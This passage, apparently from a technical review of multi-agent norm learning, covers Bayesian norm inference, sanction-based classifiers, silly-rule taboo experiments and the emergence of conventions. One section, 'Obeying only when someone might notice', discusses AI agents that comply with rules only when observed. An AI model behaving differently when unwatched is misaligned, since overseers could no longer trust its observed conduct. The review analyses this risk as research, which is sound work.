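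The approximation goes wrong when two rules explain the same behaviour. Suppose the newcomer considers two rules, one against entering a neighbour's land and one against picking apples there, and sees villagers pass up a neighbour's apples three times. Each observation is 7.4 times as likely under either rule as under neither, and no more likely under both rules than under one.

If the newcomer updates the rules separately, each starts with odds of 1 to 19. Three observations multiply these odds by about 403, which takes the belief in each rule to 0.96. If it updates them jointly, it has to consider four possibilities:

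| Rules in force | Belief before | Belief after three observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.903 | 0.022 |
| Only the rule against entering | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| Only the rule against picking | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| Both | 0.003 | 0.025 |

The newcomer now gives each rule a probability of only about 0.50. The newcomer is 98% sure that at least one is in force but can't tell which. Once one rule accounts for the behaviour, there is little reason to believe in the other as well, an effect statisticians call explaining away. To separate the two, the newcomer would have to see whether villagers walk across a part of the land that has no apples.

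Better beliefs alone would not fix the agent's behaviour. With a threshold of 0.95, separate updating makes the newcomer follow both rules, and joint updating makes it follow neither, even though it is nearly certain that it shouldn't take the apples. A sampling agent with the joint beliefs would do better, since 98% of its draws would contain at least one of the rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that later work could first judge norms individually and then combine the results into beliefs about whole sets. An agent that did this would also need a way to act on the belief that at least one of two rules holds.

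### Learning by watching

To test the agent, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put a newcomer into a village with three experienced agents: a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian. The experienced agents were certain of five norms. One prohibited picking apples on other people's land, and another prohibited picking where apples are sparse. The other three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean and the farmer's duty to pay. The newcomer looked like an egalitarian, so it could learn the cleaner's and farmer's duties only by watching. It gave each of the 68 candidate norms a starting probability of 0.05 and had 300 steps to learn. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 13 times.

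A norm counted as learned once the newcomer's belief in it reached 0.95. Recall is the share of active norms that the newcomer learned, and precision is the share of its learned norms that were active. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on these averages.

| Steps | Precision | Recall | Active norms learned | Other norms learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
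| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 3 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4 | 9 |

By the end of the episode, the newcomer had usually learned four of the five norms that the experienced agents had been taught, along with about nine false ones. Watching for longer did not correct these mistakes. In the second half of the episode, it learned roughly one more correct norm and five more false ones.

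Precision was even lower with fewer active norms. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, the newcomer ended with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.57. With two, three or four active norms, recall was about the same as with five, and precision rose with the number of norms, from 0.12 to 0.22.

#### Rules that follow from other rules

Many of the extra norms were probably consequences of the real ones. If cleaners have to act once the river is more than 30% dirty, they also have to act when it is more than 35% dirty. The list contains six of these weaker cleaning duties. The property norm likewise implies eight others, such as a ban on picking a neighbour's apple when it has fewer than four others around it. Together, the two norms imply 14 others on the list, more than enough to account for the nine or so extra norms in an average run.

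Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that agents often learned such overlapping rules, which they attribute to the mean-field approximation. They do not report how many of the extra norms overlapped in this way. A newcomer that believes an implied rule as well as the original will usually behave correctly, so in these cases the low precision makes the agent look worse than it is.

#### Prohibitions fulfilled by accident

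Other mistakes could do harm. The newcomer sometimes came to believe that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it. The belief was true by the loose definition of a norm given above, since nobody ever moved in those conditions.

A situation that never arises provides no direct evidence, so the belief must have grown in some other way. It probably grew because the ban predicts cleaning, since an agent under the ban would have a strong reason to keep the river clean to avoid getting stuck. The newcomer considers each norm alone, so it may count cleaning as evidence for the ban even though the cleaning duty already explains it.

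If the river did get that dirty, a cleaner that wrongly believed in the ban would stay where it was, just when the village most needed it to clean. It would lose 1 point for every step towards the water and gain only 1 for finishing the job.

#### A duty that is hard to carry out

The newcomer failed to learn the obligation to pay, and its belief in this norm averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay the cleaner, the farmer has to catch up with it and hand over apples, but the cleaner keeps moving. When the payment didn't arrive, the newcomer often concluded that there was no duty to pay.

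A better observer would take the farmer's attempts to pay into account. A farmer with no duty to pay has little reason to chase a cleaner while carrying apples, so the chase is evidence for the norm even if the payment fails. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a more sophisticated learner should distinguish a failure to comply with a norm from the absence of one, and they note that many human obligations are hard to fulfil.

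### Effects on reward and on the fields

In a second experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared villages where the experienced agents followed all five norms with villages where they followed none. With the norms, the group's total reward kept rising throughout the episode, and few fields were stripped bare. Without them, the share of stripped fields rose quickly and total reward did not grow as steadily.

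They also tested smaller sets of norms. The cleaning duty helped a great deal because all the apples grow faster beside a clean river. The ban on picking where apples are sparse made little difference, perhaps because the apples that agents had to leave uneaten offset the extra apples it saved.

The comparison shows that these norms are useful when agents follow them. It is weaker evidence for the value of learning them, since three of the four agents knew the norms from the start. A village with one newcomer that never learned the norms might have done almost as well, but the experiment did not test this.

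The agent has no way to judge whether a norm is worth following. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, give a method for comparing sets of rules when it is known how the environment works. They first calculate the reward *E* an agent could expect if the others all did something simple, such as standing still. They then find the share α of this reward that the agent keeps when everyone plans in the same way and obeys the rules, so each agent is guaranteed α × *E*.

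In their example, two agents start in opposite corners of a grid of four squares, and each wants to reach the other's corner. If they collide, both get nothing. A rule that allows only clockwise moves lets both arrive safely, as does one that allows only anticlockwise moves. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour shows the trade-off between α and *E*. Cars rarely get in one another's way, so α is high, but they don't get far, so *E* is low. The method assumes that everyone obeys the rules, and a newcomer to a real village cannot count on that.

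### Fast learning and what it depends on

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their agent's 300 steps with the millions that model-free learners need. Their main comparison is with *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), in which 24 agents learned which of five colours of berry to plant. Those agents had a harder task than the Bayesian newcomer, which had to choose from a list of possible rules. They started without knowing how the world worked and had no established convention to copy, so they had to discover one together.

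*NormGym* gives a closer comparison, because its model-free learners also join a community that already has a norm. The researchers trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. The better of two designs completed its task without a violation in only 12.7% of tests, and in 2.0% when the room's layout changed. A formal rule such as "don't pick apples on other people's land" would still apply in a new layout, because it covers any map with apples and marked land. But *NormGym* does not test the Bayesian agent.

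Much of the Bayesian agent's speed comes from what its designers gave it: a ready-made list of norms, a model of the world and of the other agents, a full view of the village, and a built-in preference for complying with the norms it believes exist.

The firmest limit on the agent is its list of norms, which contains only rules about concepts the designers chose, such as dirt, property and appearance. Köster and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner can never come to believe something it gave a probability of zero, however much evidence it sees. Suppose the villagers have a norm of letting the oldest person pick first. The list of 68 contains no rule about age or order, so the newcomer will either learn nothing or settle on whichever listed rule fits best. *NormGym* includes norms about the shape of a queue and moving only on certain turns, and the list could not express most of these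 either. Adding more concepts would help, but each one multiplies the number of candidate norms, and the agent has to plan separately under every candidate to predict what the others would do.

It is easier to imagine how the agent would do without its other advantages. In a standard Melting Pot world, where agents see only part of the map, a newcomer in the orchard would miss most of the cleaning. A wrong idea of what the others want could lead it to infer false norms, as with the shady detour. Both problems should make learning slower and less reliable, though Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not measure by how much.

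They defend building in a motivation to comply by arguing that designers can often give a machine one. That is reasonable for a single robot joining a human group, but it doesn't explain why agents with other motives would follow the norms, and no agent in these experiments punishes another.

### Replacing the hand-built parts

Several later projects reuse part of this design. The most direct extension, *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024), adapts the agent to a clinic for patients with vertigo. The agents had to learn two real protocols, which require doctors to use three particular diagnostic tests and to attend a teaching session every 31 steps. In each run, the researchers mixed these protocols with six made-up norms drawn from a set of 30.

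Li and colleagues kept the mean-field approximation but wanted to stop agents from learning pointless norms. Every 100 steps, their agents try out the norms they believe in and adjust their beliefs based on how well this works. The researchers also smooth the updates so that beliefs don't change abruptly. In a group of ten, agents learned the testing protocol in about 1,500 steps. After 5,000 steps in a group of 20, the average beliefs in the two protocols were 0.87 and 0.80, higher than for any made-up norm.

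This is weaker evidence of norm inference than it seems. The agents received a reward of 1 for complying with either real protocol and a penalty for breaking it, so they could find out whether a norm was real by trying it. The village newcomer received no such feedback. An agent that tests norms this way would also reject any real norm that brings no visible benefit, and human groups enforce many of those.

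*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) also learns norms as short, human-readable rules, by combining an agent's own exploration with imitation of experts. These rules are defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them. For example, a fire in a neighbour's house might override a ban on crossing their land. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent can weigh the penalty for breaking a prohibition against other rewards, but it cannot learn that a rule has exceptions.

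Language models could remove the need for a fixed list of rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a norm could be an ordinary sentence, with a language model judging whether someone's behaviour complies with it. A language model could also supply the starting beliefs or translate a legal document into formal rules.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes several short computer programs that might produce an agent's observed behaviour. Bayesian inference then weighs the programs by how well they predict the agent's actions. Each program gives its predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With five possible actions and an ε of 0.1, the predicted action gets a probability of 0.9 and each other action gets 0.025. When one program predicts an action correctly and another does not, the ratio of their weights therefore shifts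 by a factor of 36 in favour of the correct one.

Such a program can contain concepts that nobody listed in advance, such as age or the order of a queue. But it describes only one agent, and it mixes that agent's tastes and habits with any norms the agent follows. To learn the village's norms, a newcomer would still have to find what the programs for different villagers have in common, then work out which of the common parts are rules.

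A language model could also supply the model of the world and of what the villagers want. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* uses a language model to write a new agent model for each situation from a description in words, then uses that agent model for Bayesian inference. A newcomer built this way could enter a village its designers had never seen, but its conclusions about norms would depend on how accurately the language model described what the villagers want.

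## Learning norms from punishment

The Bayesian newcomer learned its village's norms even though nobody there punished anyone. A model-free learner has no list of norms or model of what others want, but it can learn from punishment.

Two papers address why agents would punish one another and how they would come to punish the same things. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents agents that learn from a record of punishments what their group disapproves of. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce and obey rules that are fixed in advance.

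### A public record of sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues take an ordinary Markov game and add sanctions that everybody can observe. Whenever agent *i* is close enough to hit agent *j* with its beam, *i* has a sanctioning opportunity. If *i* fires, this counts as disapproval of *j*, and if *i* holds its fire, it counts as approval. Each opportunity adds an entry to the public record:

(i, j, c, z)

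Here *c* is the context, meaning what *i* saw just before it decided, and *z* is 1 if *i* fired and 0 if it did not. Every agent receives every entry, including those about agents it cannot see.

The researchers compare this to driving. Each honk counts as a disapproval, and each moment when a driver could honk at another but doesn't counts as an approval. A shared database of dashcam and microphone recordings would make these approvals and disapprovals public, as gossip could in a village.

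The record includes neither the agents' rewards nor their reasons for firing. Hughes and colleagues' inequality-averse agents needed to know others' rewards to compare themselves with them. Human drivers cannot publish their rewards, but they can show disapproval by honking. Because the record omits reasons, an agent that fires to get a rival away from a berry produces the same entry as one that fires to punish.

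### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky and colleagues call their agent the Classifier Norm Model. It has two neural networks, neither of which explicitly models what other agents want or believe. The classifier looks at a context and estimates the probability Ψ(c) that a member of the group would fire. It learns from the record by reducing this error:

−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))

If an agent fires, the error is 0.11 when the classifier gave a probability of 0.9 for that context, and 2.30 when it gave 0.1.

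The other network is the agent's policy. It learns from the ordinary rewards of the game plus an extra reward for punishing as the group would:

- +α for firing when Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β for firing when Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0 for not firing

The agent gets no extra reward for complying, but learns to comply because it is punished with a beam. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead gave their agents a built-in penalty for breaking norms and no way to enforce them.

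The classifier stops learning partway through training, after 50 or 100 million steps depending on the world, while the policy continues to learn. Once a behaviour has died out, the record gains no new examples of agents punishing it, and a classifier that kept learning might stop predicting the group's disapproval.

### Worlds with several ways to cooperate

The first test world, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries. Agents can replant a site in another colour. At each step, an empty site grows a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour, so berries grow fastest when one colour dominates. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other.

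The table applies this rule to an orchard where all sites are empty and all agents eat equal shares of each colour.

| Planting | New berries per 1,000 steps | Total reward from them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A third of each colour | 123 | 164 |
| All blue | 369 | 369 |
| All red or all green | 369 | 553 |

The agents have to settle on a colour despite their different tastes, which the researchers call the start-up problem. Enough of them must also plant, although each would rather eat, which is the free-rider problem. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so grey agents are usually free-riding.

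The second world is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind, and cleaning both equally is no better than cleaning neither. (The growth formula in the paper's appendix seems to contain a misprint. As written, it would make apples grow at nearly the same rate whatever the agents cleaned.) Here too, an agent's colour shows what it last cleaned, or that it has been eating without cleaning.

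### Better returns from the same number of zaps

The baseline was the same reinforcement learner without the classifier or the extra reward. Vinitsky and colleagues ran each kind of agent 20 times in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 times in Clean Up. In both worlds, groups with the classifier earned more in total than baseline groups. The paper shows these returns only in graphs. The returns include the losses that agents suffer from the beam but exclude the extra reward for punishing, so that reward does not itself explain the gain.

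In Allelopathic Harvest, the dominant colour came to occupy more than half of the sites on average. In Clean Up, agents concentrated more on one kind of pollution. Results varied widely between runs, and one Allelopathic Harvest group eventually returned to complete free-riding.

The agents earned more, although the number of shots stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up. Their targets changed. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents planting the dominant colour became less likely to be hit than those free-riding or planting the second most common colour. A free-rider could therefore learn by trial and error that planting the dominant colour was safer.

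### How an accident becomes a norm

Untrained agents fire almost at random, but some patterns will appear by chance, and others may come from competition over berries. The classifier can turn a weak pattern into a rule because, according to the appendix, its training gives the recorded shots the same total weight as the far more numerous occasions when agents did not fire. Ψ(c) therefore passes 0.5 in any context where agents fire more often than average, even if they seldom fire there.

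Suppose agents have as many chances to fire at grey neighbours as at red ones, and fire at grey 6% of the time and at red 4% of the time. A classifier that learned these frequencies directly would output 0.06 and 0.04, so nothing would count as a transgression. With equal weighting, it outputs about 0.55 for grey and 0.44 for red. An agent in Allelopathic Harvest then earns an extra 0.2 for hitting a grey neighbour and loses 0.4 for hitting a red one. It fires at grey agents more and red agents less, which strengthens the pattern in everyone's record. Free-riding becomes more dangerous, so more agents plant red, and red berries grow faster.

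Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It can happen whether or not red is a good choice. The group could have settled on blue if chance had favoured it, and a number of groups did. An all-blue orchard yields more than twice the reward of an even mixture, so the norm is useful, but no agent would be worse off if the group had chosen red or green. An agent that replants a few sites in red cannot change the norm alone. Its berries will grow slowly, and other agents will punish it for its colour.

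The choice of colour is a convention that the group also enforces as a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives driving on the correct side of the road as another example.

### Removing parts of the agent

To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers changed one at a time and ran each version ten times in Clean Up:

- **Continuous learning.** When the classifier never stopped learning, total reward rose sharply and then fell. The classifier may have forgotten what the group used to punish. Alternatively, once most agents were cooperating, stray shots at cooperators may have taught it that cooperation was wrong.
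- **Private records.** When each agent learned only from sanctions it had seen itself, the group did better than the baseline but worse than with a public record. Each classifier had far fewer examples to learn from.
- **Equal rewards and penalties.** In the main experiments, the penalty β was twice the reward α. Setting both to 0.9 reduced total reward slightly, but it stayed above the baseline. An apple is worth 1, so it could now pay to fire at a cooperator if this won the agent an extra apple.

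The classifier bases each judgement on a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violation is visible at that moment. In this environment, an agent's colour can reveal a violation. Once one berry dominated, there was little left to replant, and agents rapidly recoloured berries to avoid looking like free-riders. The researchers therefore made agents less likely to turn grey as the orchard became more uniform. Breaking a norm of letting a patch rest after a harvest would not show in an agent's colour, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier might need video to learn norms of that kind.

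### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

In Köster and colleagues' experiment, the environment determines what the group disapproves of, so agents do not have to discover it. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, spend 1,000 steps looking for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries are plentiful, so there is little competition. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent earns only 1 point per berry.

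This is hard to learn by trial and error. An agent that eats every ten steps will have eaten about nine other berries before the poison takes effect, and any of them might be to blame. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem. A taboo can help by moving the penalty closer to the act. When an agent eats a taboo berry, it changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it cannot see its own mark. The others can then fire at it, with these payoffs:

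| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | 35 | −55 |

A successful punishment removes the mark. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No rules:** no berry is taboo, so nobody ever has a mark.
- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo.

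Ignoring the time spent aiming, firing increases an agent's expected reward only when more than 57% of its targets are marked. Ignoring poison, eating a taboo berry increases its expected reward unless the chance of punishment is above about 11%. An agent therefore has little reason to obey the taboo until the others are reasonably good at punishing.

### The middle of training

Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of taboos, but never without rules. Their total reward at the end of training was also higher with taboos, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

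The harmless taboo looks like pure waste. It puts a perfectly good berry off limits and leads to punishments that cost the group 20 points each. To measure its effect, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with the important rule alone to 15 populations with both taboos. Those with the silly rule earned significantly more in three periods:

| Period | t (28 degrees of freedom) | p |
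| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 |

The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage was temporary, and the experiment provides no evidence that a group of fully trained agents would earn more with a silly rule.

In both conditions with taboos, agents first stopped firing at unmarked neighbours, then became better at punishing marked ones, and finally ate fewer taboo berries. Early on, agents with two taboos broke more rules and punished one another more than agents with one taboo. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many were available.

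### Why the extra taboo helped

Köster and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing enforcement from compliance. To enforce any taboo, an agent has to spot a marked neighbour, chase it and aim, whichever berry the neighbour ate. Complying is specific to each taboo, because the agent has to recognise the particular berry it must avoid. The silly rule gives agents more violations on which to practise enforcement, so punishment becomes quicker and more certain, which makes both taboos easier to learn.

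If this is right, populations that punish more early in training should spend less time poisoned later. In the important-rule condition, more punishment during the first 200 million steps correlated strongly with less time poisoned during the next 200 million (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). In the silly-rule condition, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). The silly-rule populations all punished a lot and avoided poison fairly well, so they differed less from one another.

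Agents in a group also affect one another, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The researchers therefore took single agents from various stages of training, switched off their learning, and put each in an otherwise empty room with one object for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the silly rule punished a marked agent more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more. Early punishment correlated with later interest in the poisonous berry at −0.86 with the important rule and −0.46 with the silly rule (p = 0.085).

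The game differed between conditions only in the second taboo, so the comparison is good evidence that the taboo helped. The evidence that it helped by giving agents practice is weaker, because the correlations are clear in only one condition.

The design also makes it unusually easy to transfer practice from one taboo to the other. Violators of both turn the same colour, so agents don't have to learn to recognise each kind of violation separately, which is the part of enforcement that differs between norms. In a village, spotting a stolen apple and spotting the wrong kind of hat are different skills. People may also learn to enforce norms without practising. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules that they then apply to new ones.

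An earlier version of the berry study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that some populations with only the important rule relapsed into firing at unmarked agents, whereas those that also had the silly rule did not. The benefit of the silly rule also tended to be larger when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to work, both of which make the poisonous berry harder to identify. This pattern was uneven, however. Across group sizes from six to ten agents, the benefit was largest with eight, the number used in the main experiment.

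### Silly rules as a sign that the group enforces its rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proposed a different benefit of silly rules. Their agents know all the rules and need no practice in punishing, but they don't know how many other members would punish a violation. That number determines whether the group is worth belonging to.

They introduce the idea with the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The other villagers mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with them. His arrows harm nobody, but the villagers' reaction shows that they care about their rules.

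In the model, pairs of agents meet repeatedly. One is the potential victim of a violation and the other is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is the kind of agent that punishes, and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Under both kinds of rule, each agent learns whether the other is a punisher. Before each meeting, an agent can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on.

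Staying in a group is worthwhile if more than half of its members are punishers. Suppose the true share is 60%, but something has made the agents less certain of it. In the simulations, each agent then has a belief equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If the next bystander does not punish, the agent's estimate falls from 0.6 to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and it may leave a group worth staying in. If there are nine silly interactions for every important one, the agent will see about ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise see one. If six of them are punishers, its estimate will be 7.2/12 = 0.6, and it will have risked a loss only once.

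After such a shock, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 important interactions per agent if 90% of their interactions involved silly rules. These groups had an average of 50 of their original 100 members left. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage too, because members were better off leaving.

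These benefits depend on silly rules reducing payoffs only slightly. Punishers give up a little of their payoff in every interaction to show that they are punishers. If they lose 0.02 each time, they lose 0.2 over ten interactions. If 60% of the members are punishers, the one important interaction among the ten brings an expected gain of only 0.1, since an agent is the victim half of the time. In the simulations with a loss of 0.02 per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were.

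The two explanations can both be true, since silly rules can give agents practice, as in Köster and colleagues' experiment, as well as information, as in this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer from their model that if many self-driving cars ignored the silly rules of the road, human drivers might find it harder to tell whether others still enforced the important ones. The norms in *NormGym*'s tests of language models are deliberately arbitrary too.

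### What a sanction teaches and what it motivates

When a villager scolds a child for taking an apple, the child has a reason not to do it again, and everyone within earshot has evidence of a rule. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) centres its account on the second effect, treating a sanction as information that changes how people are likely to behave, including people who only hear about it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* adds that newcomers can feel pressure to conform when they see others sanctioned.

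Punishment mainly gives the berry-eating agents an incentive. An agent that watches one neighbour punish another receives no reward or penalty, so it learns little about which berry to avoid. To learn that, it has to eat the berry and be punished itself. Cranefield and colleagues' observers, by contrast, can learn entirely from punishments that others receive.

In the Classifier Norm Model, agents learn what to punish from the public record of sanctions, and the punishments they receive motivate them to comply. The extra reward applies only to punishing, so the record affects compliance mostly indirectly, by making the agents' punishments more consistent.

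Harm from another agent can also be a strong motive to change behavior but poor evidence of a norm. If a rival fires at an agent to get its apple, the agent has a reason to stay away but has not broken a norm. A raised eyebrow may be excellent evidence of a norm but only a weak motive to follow it. Köster and colleagues suggest that their beam could represent such a gesture, and the lost points the shame it causes.

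*Punish and Voice* separates the two effects in an experiment with people. Participants in a public-good game could punish one another, send messages about the norm, or do both. Punishment promoted cooperation more when it came with a message. The study also simulates agents whose choices depend on self-interest and the norm's salience, to test whether these two factors could explain the human results.

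In *Normative Modules* (2024), an agent uses criticism from its community to learn which of several institutions has rules that the community enforces. In a test where the only institution had no authority, the agent learned to disregard that institution's rules as the number of other agents grew.

### Who sets the rules and pays the punishers

Köster and colleagues set the taboos themselves, and their agents punished because doing so earned them 15 points. The researchers acknowledge this and say that their work does not prove that punishment would evolve. They defend the fixed taboos as a way to study how agents learn to enforce and comply with rules, separately from where the rules come from. They compare their setup to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker could publicly declare an act unlawful but ordinary people had to do the enforcing.

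People may punish violators because others would punish them for failing to. Köster and colleagues expect that their agents would learn to punish for this reason if they were also marked for failing to punish a violator, but they did not test this.

The Classifier Norm Model answers half of the objection. Its groups produce their own norms, although the colours the designers gave the agents limit what those norms can be about. But the designers still built in the preference for punishing as others do. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests where people might get such a preference. It argues that much enforcement may come from a general tendency to like familiar behaviour and dislike the unexpected, which makes people friendlier to those who do the usual thing. A group with only this tendency would also punish new behaviour that was harmless.

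A third option is to make the rules visible without adding a special motive. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi et al.) places an "altar" in the world that shows which actions the group considers punishable, and compares simple independent learners with and without it.

### Costly punishment and bad norms

Punishment can also do more harm than good. In the berry experiment, the benefit of the taboo on the poisonous berry outweighed the effort of enforcing it because the agents could not learn to avoid the poison otherwise. Where agents can easily learn to avoid a danger by themselves, the same enforcement might be a waste.

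The Classifier Norm Model can also entrench a norm that suits nobody, as it did with blue berries. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games it might always select harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for studying human societies, because real groups have many such norms. That is a fair defence of the model as social science, but the problem remains for anyone who wants to use these agents in a real system. The agents cannot compare their norm with the alternatives, and once the classifier stops learning, they cannot update what they treat as deserving punishment.

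### Obeying only when someone might notice

An agent that learns from punishment may learn only to avoid being caught. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that an AI system trained by reinforcement learning learns "Do not do X" as "doing X costs something if noticed". An agent that always complies and one that complies only when someone might notice behave the same whenever they are scored, so training cannot reward the first more than the second.

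In the berry experiment's empty-room tests, agents avoided taboo berries even though nobody was there to punish them. But during training, eating a taboo berry left a mark that lasted until another agent punished the eater, so an agent that ate one out of sight could still be punished later. The agents therefore had little reason to learn to behave differently when alone. If marks faded after a few steps, they might learn to check for others before eating. The tests also switched off learning, so they cannot show how long the agents would have kept avoiding the berries once punishment had stopped.

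*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone follows a norm for its own sake by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. For these agents, that would mean disabling the beam and letting them continue to learn. An agent that had learned only to avoid punishment should eventually start eating the harmless taboo berry again.

Baum and colleagues would rather remove the forbidden option than rely on an agent's motives. In the village, they would fence off the apple tree. They accept that this works only for rules designers can specify precisely, and that norms that need interpretation will still require oversight. Designers can also give an agent an internal penalty for breaking norms, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did. That penalty applies whether or not anyone is watching, but the agent still has to learn what the norms are. Sanctions can help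 it do so even if it never fears being sanctioned.

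## How groups settle on conventions and pass them to newcomers

Groups can also settle on a convention without punishment. When two people both gain by making the same choice, each has a reason to do what they expect the other to do. If enough pairs agree this way, the whole group can end up making the same choice even though nobody proposed it.

### Agreement in pairs

In the simplest models, agents meet in random pairs and choose between equally good options, such as passing on the left or the right. Both gain if their choices match. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) places such games in a line of research that includes Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) and Sen and Airiau (2007). In these models, agents settle on one of several workable outcomes through repeated local meetings.

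The naming game applies the idea to words. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, summarise its standard rules:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word for some object, picked at random from the words it knows. If it knows none, it invents one.
3. If the hearer knows the word, both agents forget every other word for the object.
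4. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds it to its list.

Suppose four villagers need a name for a new fruit. The table shows one way their first six meetings could go, with the words each villager knows afterwards.

| Meeting | Word | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann speaks to Bob | pim (invented) | pim | pim | – | – |
| Cat speaks to Dan | tak (invented) | pim | pim | tak | tak |
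| Ann speaks to Cat | pim | pim | pim | tak, pim | tak |
| Bob speaks to Cat | pim | pim | pim | pim | tak |
| Cat speaks to Dan | pim | pim | pim | pim | tak, pim |
| Dan speaks to Ann | pim | pim | pim | pim | pim |

After two meetings the two words are tied, and either could become the convention. Pim takes the lead only because Cat happens to meet Ann and then Bob. If Dan had spoken to Cat in between, she would have gone back to tak.

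Once three villagers say pim and one says tak, pim has an 83% chance of winning, counting every possible order of later meetings. If each villager simply copied the word of a random partner, pim's chance would be 75%, equal to its share of the group. The naming game favours the majority more strongly because a villager who knows both words keeps whichever one next succeeds, which is usually the more common one. Even if Dan had said tak in the last meeting, pim would have won 87% of the time.

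These villagers need no theory of mind. They don't think about what the others expect, and they don't need to know that they belong to a group.

### Three learners with no norms to copy

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian agents do reason about one another. In the experiments described earlier, a newcomer watched three experienced agents. Another experiment put three learners together in a village where nobody knew any norms. One looked like a cleaner, one like a farmer and one like an egalitarian. Each learner gave each of the 68 candidate norms a probability of 0.05 and sampled a new set to follow every 15 steps.

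If one learner draws the rule against moving while facing east, the other two treat its behaviour as evidence that the rule exists, because they assume everybody else already knows the village's norms. They become more likely to draw the rule themselves, and if they do, the first learner sees them comply and becomes more confident too. In 300 steps, the three learners make 60 draws. Even if their beliefs never changed, any given norm would have a 95% chance of appearing in at least one draw, so the learners try nearly every candidate.

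The table shows how often some of the most common norms emerged in 13 runs. The paper prints these frequencies as percentages below 1%, but they appear to be fractions of the runs. It also lists two norms twice with different frequencies, so the counts are approximate.

| Norm | Runs in which it emerged |
| --- | --- |
| Don't move while the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move while the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 |
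| Egalitarians must clean once the river is more than 30% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move while facing east | 6 |
| Don't step onto other people's land | 4 |
| Don't pick apples on other people's land | 4 |

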